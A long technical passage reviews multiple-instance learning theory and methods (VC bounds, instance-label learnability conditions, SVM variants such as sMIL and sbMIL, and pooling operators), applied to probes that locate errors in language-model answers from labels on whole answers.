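Without the assumption that instances in a bag are independent, the theory treats the amount of data needed separately from the amount of computing. Auer recounts a proof that no algorithm can learn boxes from arbitrary bags in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of measurements, unless two standard classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same.

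On data, Sabato and Tishby proved that longer bags need only slightly more examples. Their result uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. The number of examples a learner needs in the worst case grows in proportion to it. If the rules for instances have VC dimension $d$ and no bag has more than $r$ instances, the VC dimension of the resulting rules for bags is at most

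$$\max\{16,\; 2d \log_2(2er)\}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$.

The proof is mostly counting. A set of $m$ bags contains at most $rm$ instances. Two rules that agree on all these instances must also agree on all the bags, so there are at most as many ways to label the bags as there are to label the instances. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits the latter to $(erm/d)^d$. Labelling $m$ bags in every combination takes $2^m$ different labellings, so it is possible only if

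$$2^m \leq \left(\frac{erm}{d}\right)^d$$

The left side grows exponentially with $m$ and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once $m$ is large enough. Solving for that point gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on a bag's label being the "or" of its instance labels, so it also holds for the threshold and count rules, as long as the learner knows the rule.

A linear probe that has no constant term and reads activations of 4,096 entries has $d = 4{,}096$. The bound is about 47,000 for ten-token texts, 74,000 for hundred-token texts and 102,000 for thousand-token texts, so a hundredfold increase in length roughly doubles it. Sabato and Tishby also proved that the VC dimension for linear rules under the standard assumption is at least $\lfloor d/3 \rfloor \lfloor \log_2 2r \rfloor$, so some growth with length is unavoidable. These are worst-case figures. A probe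 can need far less data if a wide margin separates the two classes, and Sabato and Tishby proved that the amount needed then also grows slowly with bag size.

They also give an algorithm for bags that repeatedly calls an ordinary learner. It runs in time polynomial in the bag size if the ordinary learner is efficient and can handle one-sided errors. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) avoids the need for such a learner and also allows the instances in a bag to depend on one another.

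Sabato and Tishby prove guarantees only for bag labels, and they use a counterexample to explain why no general guarantee for instances can exist. Suppose every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Every bag is then positive, so always predicting "positive" gives the correct label for every bag. But the bag labels contain no information about which instance is the positive one, however many bags there are. Similarly, if every answer in a collection contains an error, labels on whole answers would not show where the errors are.

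### When instance labels can be learned

Doran and Ray found a condition that rules out this case. They imagine picking a bag at random, then picking an instance $x$ from it, and define

$$c(x) = P(\text{the bag is positive} \mid x)$$

A positive instance occurs only in positive bags, so $c(x) = 1$. The condition is that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every negative instance has

$$c(x) \leq 1 - \gamma$$

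In other words, each kind of negative instance must turn up in negative bags at least a share $\gamma$ of the time.

In one illustration, a learner has to recognise spoons from photographs labelled "contains a spoon" or "does not". If spoons and forks always appear together, the learner cannot tell from the labels which object is the spoon. One photograph of a fork without a spoon, labelled "does not", would be enough to distinguish them.

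Given the condition, a simple strategy works. The learner considers only rules that call every instance from a negative bag negative. Among these, it picks the one that calls as many instances from positive bags positive as it can. If the class of rules has VC dimension $d$, the number of examples needed is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

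This is a statement about data and not about computing time, since for some classes finding the best such rule is computationally hard.

Long answers can make $\gamma$ very small. If 1% of tokens are wrong, independently of one another, harmless tokens in hundred-token answers have a 63% noise rate, so $\gamma \approx 0.37$. In a thousand-token answer, $\gamma$ is about 0.00004, because almost no answer that long is error-free. Collecting error-free answers deliberately fixes this. If they make up half the training data, a typical harmless token will occur in them about half the time.

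Single-instance learning, which copies each bag's label to its instances and fits a model to the result, amounts to estimating $c(x)$. In the hundred-token example, $c(x)$ is 1 for wrong tokens and 0.63 for harmless ones. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every token, for an accuracy of 1%, but every wrong token scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. On 55 data sets, Doran and Ray tested the prediction that ordinary supervised methods can rank both instances and bags well, and they report that the results support it. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to represent $c(x)$, which a linear probe may not be. Still, the mislabelled tokens that copying produces do less harm to a ranking than to a yes-or-no classification.

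Doran and Ray's framework also allows for positive bags that contain no positive instance. In one of their photographs, bad lighting caused the software that cuts images into segments to merge a notebook with the table under it, so no segment showed the notebook alone. The same can happen with text if a trainer keeps only 50 random tokens from each long document to save memory. If 2% of the tokens in faulty documents are wrong, the sample misses them all with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. A probe can still learn to label instances from these bags, because they only add to the noise on negative instances. But labelling new documents from 50 tokens is unreliable, because 36% of the samples from faulty documents contain no wrong tokens.

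### A condition on what the classifier reads

Another condition concerns the classifier rather than the data. *LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) classifies microscope slides of tissue, treating each slide as a bag of small image patches. To prove that their method learns to label patches, Wu and colleagues restate a lemma from Jang and Kwon.

Let $H_{\text{inst}}$ be the set of rules that predict an instance's label from that instance alone, and $H_{\text{add}}$ the further rules that a network can express by drawing on anything outside the instance. According to the lemma, a network can learn instance labels only if

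$$H_{\text{add}} \subset H_{\text{inst}}$$

Whatever the network predicts with help from the rest of the bag must be something it could have predicted from the instance alone.

The proof has a gap. Its argument is that if the condition fails, the lowest achievable error on bags is less than *or equal to* the sum of the lowest achievable errors on instances. But Jang and Kwon's criterion for learnability is that the two are equal, which the inequality allows. There is also reason to doubt that the condition is strictly necessary, since a network that can use context may learn to ignore it.

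The lemma has some experimental support as a rule of thumb. Besides the results on digits, Jang and Kwon tested it on artificial web-traffic data, in which each point in time is an instance. They compared vectors describing each point alone with vectors from a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries information forward. They measured NDCG, which is higher when the relevant points have the highest scores. The original vectors scored 0.676. NDCG fell to 0.620 when the network's vectors replaced them throughout, and to 0.523 when the network's vectors were used only for the predictions. It rose to 0.714 when the network's vectors were used only to weight each point's own prediction.

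### Activations carry their context

The recurrent network is the closest of these cases to a language model, whose activations also depend on everything earlier in the sequence. Jang and Kwon state as a theorem that a method whose vectors come from a recurrent network cannot learn instance labels. If the theorem also held for language models, it would rule out locating errors from their activations.

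That is too strong for text, where a vector without context could not identify an error such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The lemma's condition holds if the instance is the activation, which is a linear probe's only input, but fails if the instance is the word, because the probe's output for a word also depends on the words before it. A probe may therefore learn which activations go with faulty answers without learning which words are wrong.

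Text violates the independence assumption, but Doran and Ray do not need it. They let each bag have its own distribution of instances and show that bags with arbitrary internal dependence fit their framework as long as $\gamma$ stays above zero. For a probe, this condition requires every harmless activation to also appear in error-free texts.

The condition usually holds for words, since a word or punctuation mark such as a full stop often occurs in error-free answers too, but it may not hold for activations. If a model writes that a bridge opened in 1923 when it opened in 1932, the activation at the next full stop can contain a trace of the mistake, and an activation with that trace might never occur in an error-free answer.

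Let $u(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is the activation at a wrong year and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is the activation at a full stop after a wrong year. If every wrong year in the training data is followed by a full stop, and wrong years are the only errors, then in every bag

$$\max_i u(x_i) = \max_i v(x_i) = Y$$

The two rules make the same prediction for every bag, so any training loss that compares these predictions with the bag labels is the same for both. Training on more answers of the same kind will not distinguish them. But in a hundred-token answer with one wrong year, $v$ misses the error and flags a harmless full stop. It classifies 98 of the 100 tokens correctly, even though it never finds an error.

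When two such rules fit the labels equally well, other features of the training determine which one the probe learns. The penalty $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$ favours small weights. A trace that is twice as strong needs only half the weight to produce the same score, so the penalty is a quarter as large. Training therefore tends to favour the position where the trace is strongest, which may not be where the error is.

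One error can also leave many traces. An error at token 40 of a hundred-token answer could affect 61 activations, its own and the 60 after it. If all of them contain a usable trace, the witness rate is 61% when the instances are activations and 1% when they are words. This would make faulty answers much easier to detect but the errors in them harder to locate.

A high score at a token therefore means that its activation resembles those that helped to identify faulty answers. The error may be at that token, before it, or even after it, since the activations of a model about to guess a date may already show signs of uncertainty at the words "opened in". Taking the first high-scoring token instead of the highest-scoring one would avoid some of the traces that follow an error, but not these early signs.

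Adding corrected copies of the faulty answers to the training data does not solve the problem, because changing 1923 to 1932 also changes the activation at the full stop, so the two still vary together. Cutting the answers short works better. Since activations never depend on later tokens, an answer that stops right after "1923" has exactly the same activations up to that point as the full answer. It is a positive bag without the full stop, and $v$ misclassifies it. An answer that stops just before "1923" is a negative bag, so any signs of uncertainty at "opened in" do not count as errors.

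Making such cuts requires knowing where the error is, which bag labels were supposed to make unnecessary. Marking a few answers may be practical even when marking the whole training set is not. Testing the probe requires some marked answers anyway, because how well its scores locate errors can be measured only on answers with marked tokens, like those of Obeso and colleagues.

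## Support vector machines for sparse bags

Doran and Ray analysed a strategy that considers only rules that label every instance in a negative bag negative. This strategy can be too hard to compute, but support vector machines offer feasible approximations. They suit probes because a linear support vector machine yields the same kind of rule as a linear probe, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The versions for bags differ mainly in the constraints they place on positive bags. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built their truth probe on one of these versions, sbMIL.

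### Margin and slack

A support vector machine looks for a boundary between two classes of vectors. Its labels are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and its score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is 0, called a hyperplane. When many hyperplanes separate the training data, the machine picks the one with the widest margin, which is the strip between $f(x) = -1$ and $f(x) = +1$. The strip is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so a wide margin means small weights. Real data rarely leave the strip empty, so each training vector has a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which its score misses the required value. Training minimises

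$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \geq 1 - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \geq 0$$

where $C$ sets the price of slack. A vector with label +1 and score 0.3 has a slack of 0.7, and one with score 2 has none. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best solution overall. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, lets the same method draw curved boundaries.

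With bags, the negative ones cause little trouble. All their instances are negative, so each should score −1 or less.

### Copying and averaging

Single-instance learning (SIL) copies the bag's label to every instance. For a positive bag $X$, the constraint is

$$f(x) \geq 1 - \xi_x \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

In a faulty answer with two wrong tokens in a hundred, 98 of these constraints push a harmless token the wrong way. Negative bags push the other way, and in a support vector machine the majority wins. Take a harmless token with 63% of its occurrences in faulty answers, the figure worked out earlier for independent errors. If the token scores $s$, between −1 and 1, a hundred occurrences have a total slack of

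$$63(1 - s) + 37(1 + s) = 100 - 26s$$

The total is lowest when the harmless token has score $s = 1$, a score that would also satisfy the constraint for a wrong token.

A logistic probe would still rank the wrong token higher, because it estimates the probability that a token comes from a faulty answer. Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, prove that copied labels can produce a good ranking, but their proof is for training that minimises squared error, which also estimates this probability. Minimising slack does not estimate it, so a support vector machine can lose a ranking that other forms of SIL would keep. Whether it does depends on how the penalty on the weights breaks the tie.

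The normalized set kernel (NSK) turns each bag into a single vector by adding up its instances and dividing by a normalising factor. It comes from Gartner, Flach and colleagues, in *Multi-Instance Kernels*, who show that a kernel on bags can separate positive from negative ones under natural assumptions. Bunescu and Mooney (2007), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Sparse Positive Bags*, use a version that divides by the number of instances $n$. For a linear rule, the score of the average vector is the average of the scores, so the constraint on a positive bag is

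$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X} f(x) \geq 1 - \xi_X$$

Any rule that satisfies SIL's constraints without slack also satisfies this constraint, and some rules satisfy only this one. The constraint is still very strict for sparse bags. In a bag of $n$ instances, if every instance except the witness scores −1, the witness must score $2n - 1$ to bring the average up to 1, which is 19 in a bag of ten and 199 in a bag of a hundred. Such scores need large weights, which the objective penalizes, so training tends to raise the scores of harmless instances or allow slack instead. Bunescu and Mooney object that the constraint implicitly treats every instance in the bag as positive.

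### Relabelling and retraining

Instead of fixing the labels in advance, a machine can try to work them out. Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann, in *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, propose two ways to do so. In mi-SVM, the label $y_i$ of each instance in a positive bag is an unknown, subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i + 1}{2} \geq 1$$

Each term is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, so this is exactly the standard assumption. The machine then has to find the labels and the hyperplane that together give the lowest objective. Trying every labelling is hopeless, since a thousand faulty four-sentence answers allow $15^{1000}$ of them. Andrews and colleagues use a loop instead:

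1. Label every instance in the positive bags +1.
2. Fit an ordinary support vector machine.
3. Relabel each instance in the positive bags by the sign of its score. If a bag now has no positive instance, label its highest-scoring one +1.
4. Return to step 2 unless no label has changed.

MI-SVM keeps just one instance per positive bag, with the constraint

$$\max_{x \in X} f(x) \geq 1 - \xi_X$$

MI-SVM first represents each positive bag by its average vector and fits an SVM. It then replaces each average with the bag's highest-scoring instance and refits, repeating until the selected instances stop changing. The other instances in positive bags then have no influence on the hyperplane. They do influence it in mi-SVM, where each instance must clear the margin on one side or incur a slack penalty. Andrews and colleagues recommend mi-SVM for labelling instances and MI-SVM for labelling bags.

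Either loop can stop at a poor solution. Suppose each instance is a single number, and there is one positive bag, $\{-3, 3\}$, and one negative bag, $\{-1, 1\}$. The rule $f(x) = x - 2$ satisfies every MI-SVM constraint with 3 as the witness, and $f(x) = -x - 2$ does so with −3. The average of the two rules is $f(x) = -2$, which scores every instance as negative and so misses the positive bag. In a convex problem, the average of two rules that satisfy every constraint would also satisfy every constraint. Here, moving gradually from one witness to the other passes through worse rules, so a loop that starts near the wrong witness may stay there. Andrews and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied how many labels changed in each round, and report that both loops were prone to nearby local minima.

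The starting point therefore matters a great deal. Bunescu and Mooney point out that mi-SVM starts from SIL and MI-SVM from the set kernel. If SIL gives every token in the faulty answers a positive score, which is possible given the calculation with 63%, step 3 changes no labels. The loop then ends after one round and returns the SIL machine. MI-SVM starts from averages, which in sparse bags differ only slightly from the average of the negative instances. If faulty answers are mostly about obscure people, the subject may affect these averages more than the errors do, and the first witnesses may be tokens that indicate obscurity.

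On the two musk data sets, mi-SVM reached accuracies of 87.4% and 83.6%, and MI-SVM reached 77.9% and 84.3%. All four scores are below those of iterated discrimination. Andrews and colleagues also tested seven categories of medical articles, treating each article as a bag and its overlapping passages of up to 50 words as instances. Averaged over the categories, linear mi-SVM reached 81.4% and linear MI-SVM 80.1%, but neither was consistently better.

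In all seven categories, mi-SVM did at least as well with a linear boundary as with either type of curved one. This is mildly encouraging for linear probes, since the passage vectors, like activations, had thousands of entries. But most of those entries were zero, which is not true of activations. It is also unclear how much the relabelling helped, because Andrews and colleagues did not report results for SIL, the SVM that mi-SVM starts from.

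### Assuming one witness per bag

Bunescu and Mooney's sparse method, sMIL, keeps the average from the set kernel but lowers the value it must reach. The standard assumption guarantees only one positive instance in a positive bag. If that instance has the label +1 and the other $n - 1$ have −1, the mean label is

$$\frac{1 - (n - 1)}{n} = \frac{2 - n}{n}$$

The constraint requires the mean score to be at least this high, apart from slack:

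$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X} f(x) \geq \frac{2 - n}{n} - \xi_X$$

| Instances in the bag | Mean score required by the set kernel | Mean score required by sMIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.98 |

With one instance per bag, SIL, the set kernel and sMIL are the same method. As a positive bag grows, the score sMIL requires of it approaches −1, the score expected of negative instances, so a large positive bag has less influence than a small one. This is reasonable because knowing that one of two sentences is false is more informative than knowing that one of a hundred is.

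The new problem is still convex, so it needs no starting labels and cannot get stuck in a local optimum as mi-SVM can. However, it constrains the average score rather than the highest score. A bag of ten meets the requirement if all ten instances score −0.8, although none is positive. The constraint can also penalize a correct rule. If the witness scores +1 and the other nine instances score −2, the mean is −1.7 and the bag incurs slack. The witness would need to score +10 to avoid this.

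On long texts, sMIL can also reach a low objective while learning very little. Suppose $w = 0$ and $b = -0.98$, so every token gets the same score whatever its activation. Positive bags of a hundred tokens then have no slack, and each negative instance has a slack of only 0.02. Bunescu and Mooney average the slack within each class before multiplying by $C$, so the objective is $0.02C$, and training can lower it by at most that much. For bags of ten tokens, the corresponding limit is $0.2C$. Moving from short statements to long answers would therefore require a considerably larger $C$ to keep the penalty on the weights from dominating.

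### Keeping instances out of the margin

The ten instances at −0.8 get through because they lie inside the margin. Bunescu and Mooney's second method, stMIL, adds a constraint to keep the instances of positive bags out of it:

$$|f(x)| \geq 1 - \xi_x \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The idea comes from transductive support vector machines, which also use unlabelled data and try to place the boundary far from them. Here the unlabelled data are the instances in positive bags, which may fall on either side of the boundary but should not be near it.

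Without slack, the two constraints together guarantee that at least one instance scores +1 or more. If none of the ten instances did, each would have to score −1 or less, so their mean would also be −1 or less, below the required minimum of −0.8.

Adding slack weakens the guarantee. A single slack variable shared between the two constraints would preserve it, but would make the problem too hard to solve efficiently. Bunescu and Mooney instead gave each constraint its own slack, which makes a positive instance more likely but not certain. The problem is still not convex, because an instance can satisfy $|f(x)| \geq 1$ with either $f(x) \geq 1$ or $f(x) \leq -1$. The algorithm starts from the sMIL solution. In each round, it replaces the concave part of the objective with a linear approximation and solves the resulting convex problem. It usually needs only a few rounds.

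### Labelling a fixed share as positive

SIL treats every instance in a positive bag as positive, while sMIL assumes only one is. The balanced method, sbMIL, covers the range between them with a parameter $\eta$, the expected witness rate. It works as follows:

1. Fit sMIL.
2. Score all the instances from all the positive bags and put them in a single ranking.
3. Label the top share $\eta$ as positive and the rest as negative.
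4. Train an ordinary support vector machine on these instances and those from the negative bags.

When $\eta = 1$, this is SIL. For smaller $\eta$, sMIL only has to rank the instances well enough to choose the labels, so it does not matter if its scores are all below zero.

Suppose there are 100 positive bags of ten instances each and $\eta = 0.1$. Of the 1,000 instances, the 100 with the highest scores get the label +1 and the other 900 get −1. If each bag has one witness and sMIL ranks all the witnesses first, every bag gets one positive label. But the procedure doesn't require this. Twenty bags might each have three instances in the top 100 and another forty might each have one, which uses up all 100 positive labels. The remaining forty bags get none, and all 400 of their instances, including their witnesses, enter the final training as negatives.

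Because $\eta$ applies to the positive bags as a group, one answer can have many positive tokens and another only a few. An answer that a reviewer wrongly marked "contains an error" may correctly get no positive labels. But sbMIL can also miss unusual errors. If sMIL gives invented dates low scores because most of the errors in the training data are wrong names, sbMIL labels the dates negative, and the final machine learns to classify them as negative. The loop in mi-SVM, by contrast, always labels at least one instance in each positive bag as positive.

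A few labelled instances are enough to estimate $\eta$. Bunescu and Mooney had none for this, so they tried ten values at intervals of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the best AUROC on held-out bags. That grid would be too coarse for tokens. If two tokens in each 100-token answer are wrong, the lowest value, 0.1, labels ten tokens per answer positive on average, so at least 80% of the positive labels are false. The grid suits sentences much better, since one wrong sentence in four is a rate of 25%. Choosing $\eta$ by its results on bags also favours the value that best detects faulty answers, which may not be the value that best locates the errors.

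### Proteins, images and musk

Bunescu and Mooney built an artificial data set from medical abstracts that mention human proteins, to test their methods on the sparsest possible bags. Each instance is a candidate pair of interacting proteins. For each pair that does interact, they made a positive bag containing that pair and a random number of negative instances. Negative bags contain random negative instances from the same pool. The full set has 670 positive and 1,040 negative bags, and a second set has about half as many of each.

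The other data were real: the two musk sets, three sets of animal photographs cut into segments, and two of the categories of medical articles from Andrews and colleagues. Each photograph set has 100 pictures of the animal and 100 without it. On every set, a bag's score was the highest score among its instances. These are the AUROC scores on bags, from tenfold cross-validation:

| Data | SIL | Set kernel | sMIL | sbMIL | stMIL |
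|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, full set | 0.574 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.880 | **0.921** |
| Proteins, half set | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.677 | **0.729** |
| Tiger | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.811 | **0.830** | 0.745 |
| Elephant | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.880 | **0.886** | 0.816 |
| Fox | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.661 | **0.698** | 0.607 |
| Musk, first set | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.869 | **0.918** | 0.795 |
| Musk, second set | 0.873 | **0.908** | 0.812 | 0.877 | 0.684 |
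| Articles, first category | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.973 | **0.974** | 0.968 |
| Articles, second category | 0.854 | **0.906** | 0.880 | **0.906** | 0.886 |

On the full protein set, SIL did little better than chance, as expected from its assumption. sMIL did no better than the set kernel, even though the bags exactly matched its assumption of one witness. Adding the transductive constraint raised AUROC from 0.872 to 0.921, a statistically significant difference. The amount of data had a larger effect, as halving the number of bags lowered sMIL's AUROC from 0.872 to 0.541, which is close to chance.

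With the transductive constraint, stMIL scored below sMIL on six of the seven real data sets, by as much as 0.128 on the second musk set. Bunescu and Mooney write that the constraint consistently lowered accuracy on real data, but their figures show a slight gain in the second category of articles. They suggest that the negative instances may explain the lower accuracy. In the protein set, the negative instances in positive bags come from the same source as those in negative bags. In real data the two groups may differ, and then it may be a mistake to treat them alike and force them out of the margin. The positive and negative instances within a bag may also be very similar, as two shapes of the same molecule can be.

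Activations have both problems. Harmless tokens in faulty answers may be about different subjects from tokens in error-free answers, and the activation at a correct token can carry a trace of an earlier error. Such a token might reasonably score near zero, but stMIL pushes its score away from zero in one direction or the other. The gain on the protein set is therefore weak evidence that stMIL would work for probes.

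The balanced method did best overall, coming first on five of the nine data sets and second on the other four. It beat SIL on all nine. On the photographs, sMIL also beat all the older methods, including one that represents a bag by the highest and lowest value of each feature. But none of the new methods differed statistically significantly from the best older one on any of the three animals.

Tuning may explain part of sbMIL's lead. Bunescu and Mooney chose $\eta$ separately for each training set and left all other parameters at their default values, so only sbMIL was tuned to the data. And because sbMIL with $\eta = 1$ is SIL, tuning $\eta$ could yield SIL wherever SIL worked best.

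The simple methods were competitive on the musk data. SIL scored 0.878 on the first set, ahead of both the set kernel and sMIL. On the second set, the set kernel scored highest and SIL was only 0.004 behind sbMIL. Bunescu and Mooney expected the musk and article bags to be much less sparse than the photographs, which would explain why copying each bag's label to its instances did less harm.

None of these scores measures whether a method found the right instances. Bunescu and Mooney measured only how well each method ranked bags, even on the protein data, where they knew which instance in each positive bag was the witness.

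### How ordinary methods compare

Other learners besides support vector machines also work well without special treatment of bags. In *Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning*, Ray and Craven (2005) compared ordinary and bag-based versions of several learners, including logistic regression and support vector machines with curved boundaries. Some bag-based versions were consistently better than their ordinary counterparts, but none was best on every kind of data. In several domains, an ordinary method beat every bag-based method they tried.

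They also found that a high cost for false positives can improve an ordinary learner. The harmless token with 63% of its occurrences in faulty answers shows how this can work. If slack in error-free answers costs $k$ times as much as slack in faulty ones, the total for a hundred occurrences becomes

$$63(1 - s) + 37k(1 + s)$$

For any $k$ above $63/37$, or about 1.7, the lowest total is at $s = -1$ instead of $s = 1$. Wrong tokens never occur in error-free answers, so the weight doesn't affect their scores, and the best score for them is still at least +1. In this idealised case, a single weight in the objective can fix SIL without relabelling. Longer answers need a larger weight. If 99% of a harmless token's occurrences are in faulty answers, $k$ must exceed 99, and the result then depends on the few error-free answers in the training data.

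Ordinary methods become more competitive as the witness rate rises. In experiments by Carbonneau and colleagues, these methods labelled instances about as well as bag-based methods once the rate passed 50%. One wrong token in a hundred gives a rate of only 1%, but traces of the error in later activations can raise the rate above 50%. A probe trained by copying the answer's label to every token may then detect faulty answers as well as any of the methods for sparse bags.

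## Pooling, and whether it respects the assumption

The support vector machines in the last section use constraints to select which instances count. Probes trained by gradient descent usually use pooling instead, which combines the instances in a bag into one score $S$. Training compares $S$ with the bag's label. The pooling operation determines which rules the probe can learn and how a label on a whole answer affects what the probe learns from each token.

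### Scores first or vectors first

Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, describe two orders in which to work. Instance-based aggregation scores each instance and then pools the scores. Embedding-based aggregation pools the vectors and scores the result once:

$$S(X) = \text{pool}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(X) = f\big(\text{pool}(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

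The first order also produces a score for every instance. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses this to train a model to score individual reasoning steps, with labels only for the outcome.

For a linear probe, the two orders often give the same answer. If pooling takes a weighted average with weights $a_i$ that sum to 1, then

$$w \cdot \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big) + b = \sum_i a_i (w \cdot x_i + b)$$

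They come apart when a nonlinear layer follows the pooling, or when pooling takes the maximum of each entry of the vectors separately.

A bag has no order, so shuffling its instances must leave the score unchanged. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, start from a theorem that a score has this property if and only if it can take the form

$$S(X) = g\Big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big)$$

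for suitable functions $f$ and $g$. With flexible enough networks for $f$ and $g$, a model can therefore learn any rule that ignores order, including rules that break the standard assumption.

### The operators

Let $s_i$ be the score of instance $i$.

| Operator | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ |
| Top-$k$ mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T} s_i$, where $T$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring instances |
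| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ |
| Log-mean-exp | $\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s_i}\big)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with learned weights $a_i$ that sum to 1 |

Attention pooling in its usual form comes from Ilse and colleagues, who wanted an operator that could adapt to the data. A small network computes the weights from the instances themselves:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp\big(u^\top \tanh(V x_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(u^\top \tanh(V x_j)\big)}$$

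Training fits the matrix $V$ and the vector $u$. The $\tanh$ function maps each number to between −1 and 1. Ilse and colleagues pass the weighted average of the vectors to a classifier. Their gated version multiplies each $\tanh$ output by a second learned number between 0 and 1, because $\tanh$ is almost linear for small inputs and may not capture complicated relations.

Suppose one wrong token scores 4, every harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags a text whose pooled score is above 0.

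| Operator | 1 wrong, 9 harmless | 1 wrong, 99 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Attention, if $a_i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i}$ | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Top-2 mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the top 10% | 4 | −1.4 |
| Log-mean-exp | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Mean | −1.4 | −1.94 |

The mean doesn't detect the error even in the short text. Log-mean-exp does, because a score of 4 adds $e^4 \approx 55$ to the sum while a score of −2 adds only $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, but dividing by $n$ lowers the result as the text grows. A sharper version, $\frac{1}{r}\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{r s_i}\big)$, is at most $(\log n)/r$ below the maximum. With $r = 2$, the long text scores 1.7. Log-mean-exp without the division by $n$ is log-sum-exp, which *SparseConvMIL* (2021) describes as a smooth approximation to the maximum.

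### How a label reaches the tokens

With a linear probe, a predicted probability $p$ and the usual logistic loss $L$, one bag contributes this gradient to the weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - Y)\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i}\, x_i$$

The factor $\partial S / \partial s_i$ is the share of the correction that goes to instance $i$. It is 1 for the top-scoring instance and 0 for the rest under the maximum, and $1/n$ for every instance under the mean. Log-mean-exp gives the wrong token 98% of the correction in the ten-token text and 80% in the hundred-token text.

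With maximum pooling, the probe therefore learns from one token per text at each step, and early in training that token may be the wrong one. If "of" happens to score highest in a faulty answer, the step raises the score of "of". It will then tend to score highest in error-free answers too, and training on those lowers its score again. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, classify tissue slides cut into patches, and process several slides in each step so that such errors can cancel. Using three slides instead of one slightly raised a measure of how well the model located tumours, from 0.346 to 0.365. They also found that neural networks with maximum pooling can memorise individual patches, fitting the training slides perfectly while doing little better than guessing on new ones.

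Mean pooling gives every token's score the same gradient, so in a 100-token faulty answer with two wrong tokens, the 98 harmless tokens are pushed up as much as the wrong ones. For a linear probe, this amounts to logistic regression on each text's average activation. Training is therefore stable and has no bad local optima, but when bags are sparse, the average activations of faulty and correct answers are almost the same.

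Ilse and colleagues compared the operators on two sets of tissue images cut into patches, one with 58 images of breast tissue and one with 100 of colon tissue. These are the AUROC scores on whole images:

| Pooling | Breast | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of scores | 0.612 | 0.914 |
| Mean of scores | 0.719 | 0.866 |
| Maximum of each vector entry | 0.650 | 0.918 |
| Mean of vectors | 0.796 | 0.940 |
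| Attention | 0.775 | 0.968 |
| Gated attention | 0.799 | 0.968 |

Attention clearly did best on the colon images. On the breast images, a plain average of the vectors did as well as gated attention, within the margin of error. Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to pool instance scores, but on these images averaging the scores beat taking their maximum by 0.107. On artificial bags of handwritten digits, attention needed fewer training bags than the other operators, and the differences mostly disappeared with enough data.

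### What adding an instance may do

A new paragraph cannot remove an error from an earlier one. Under the standard assumption, adding an instance must therefore never turn a positive bag negative. Liu and colleagues prove a slightly stronger property for the maximum, monotonicity:

$$S(X \cup \{x\}) = \max\{S(X),\, s(x)\} \geq S(X)$$

The words "only if" in the assumption add another requirement, that a bag of negative instances must stay negative. The operators compare as follows, with 0 as the threshold for instances and bags alike:

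| Pooling | Can an added instance turn a positive bag negative? | Can negative instances alone make a bag positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of scores | No | No |
| Top-$k$ mean, fixed $k$ | No, once the bag has $k$ instances | No |
| Log-sum-exp | No | Yes |
| Log-mean-exp | Yes | No |
| Mean | Yes | No |
| Attention, linear probe | Yes | No |
| Maximum of each entry, then signed weights | Yes | Yes |

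Only the maximum of scores follows the assumption completely. The top-$k$ mean has two good answers in the table but can miss a lone witness, as in the worked example, which scores −0.8 with $k = 5$. Log-sum-exp can give a positive score to a bag with no witness, such as one with eight instances at −2.

Log-mean-exp fails in the worked example, where adding 90 harmless tokens lowered the score from 1.7 to −0.4. Attention can fail after adding just one token. Its weights are learned separately from the scores, so a token that scores −5 can get 90% of the weight. If the other 10% goes to a wrong token that scores 4, the text scores $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 5 = -4.1$. A probe could learn this way that a polite closing phrase cancels an error.

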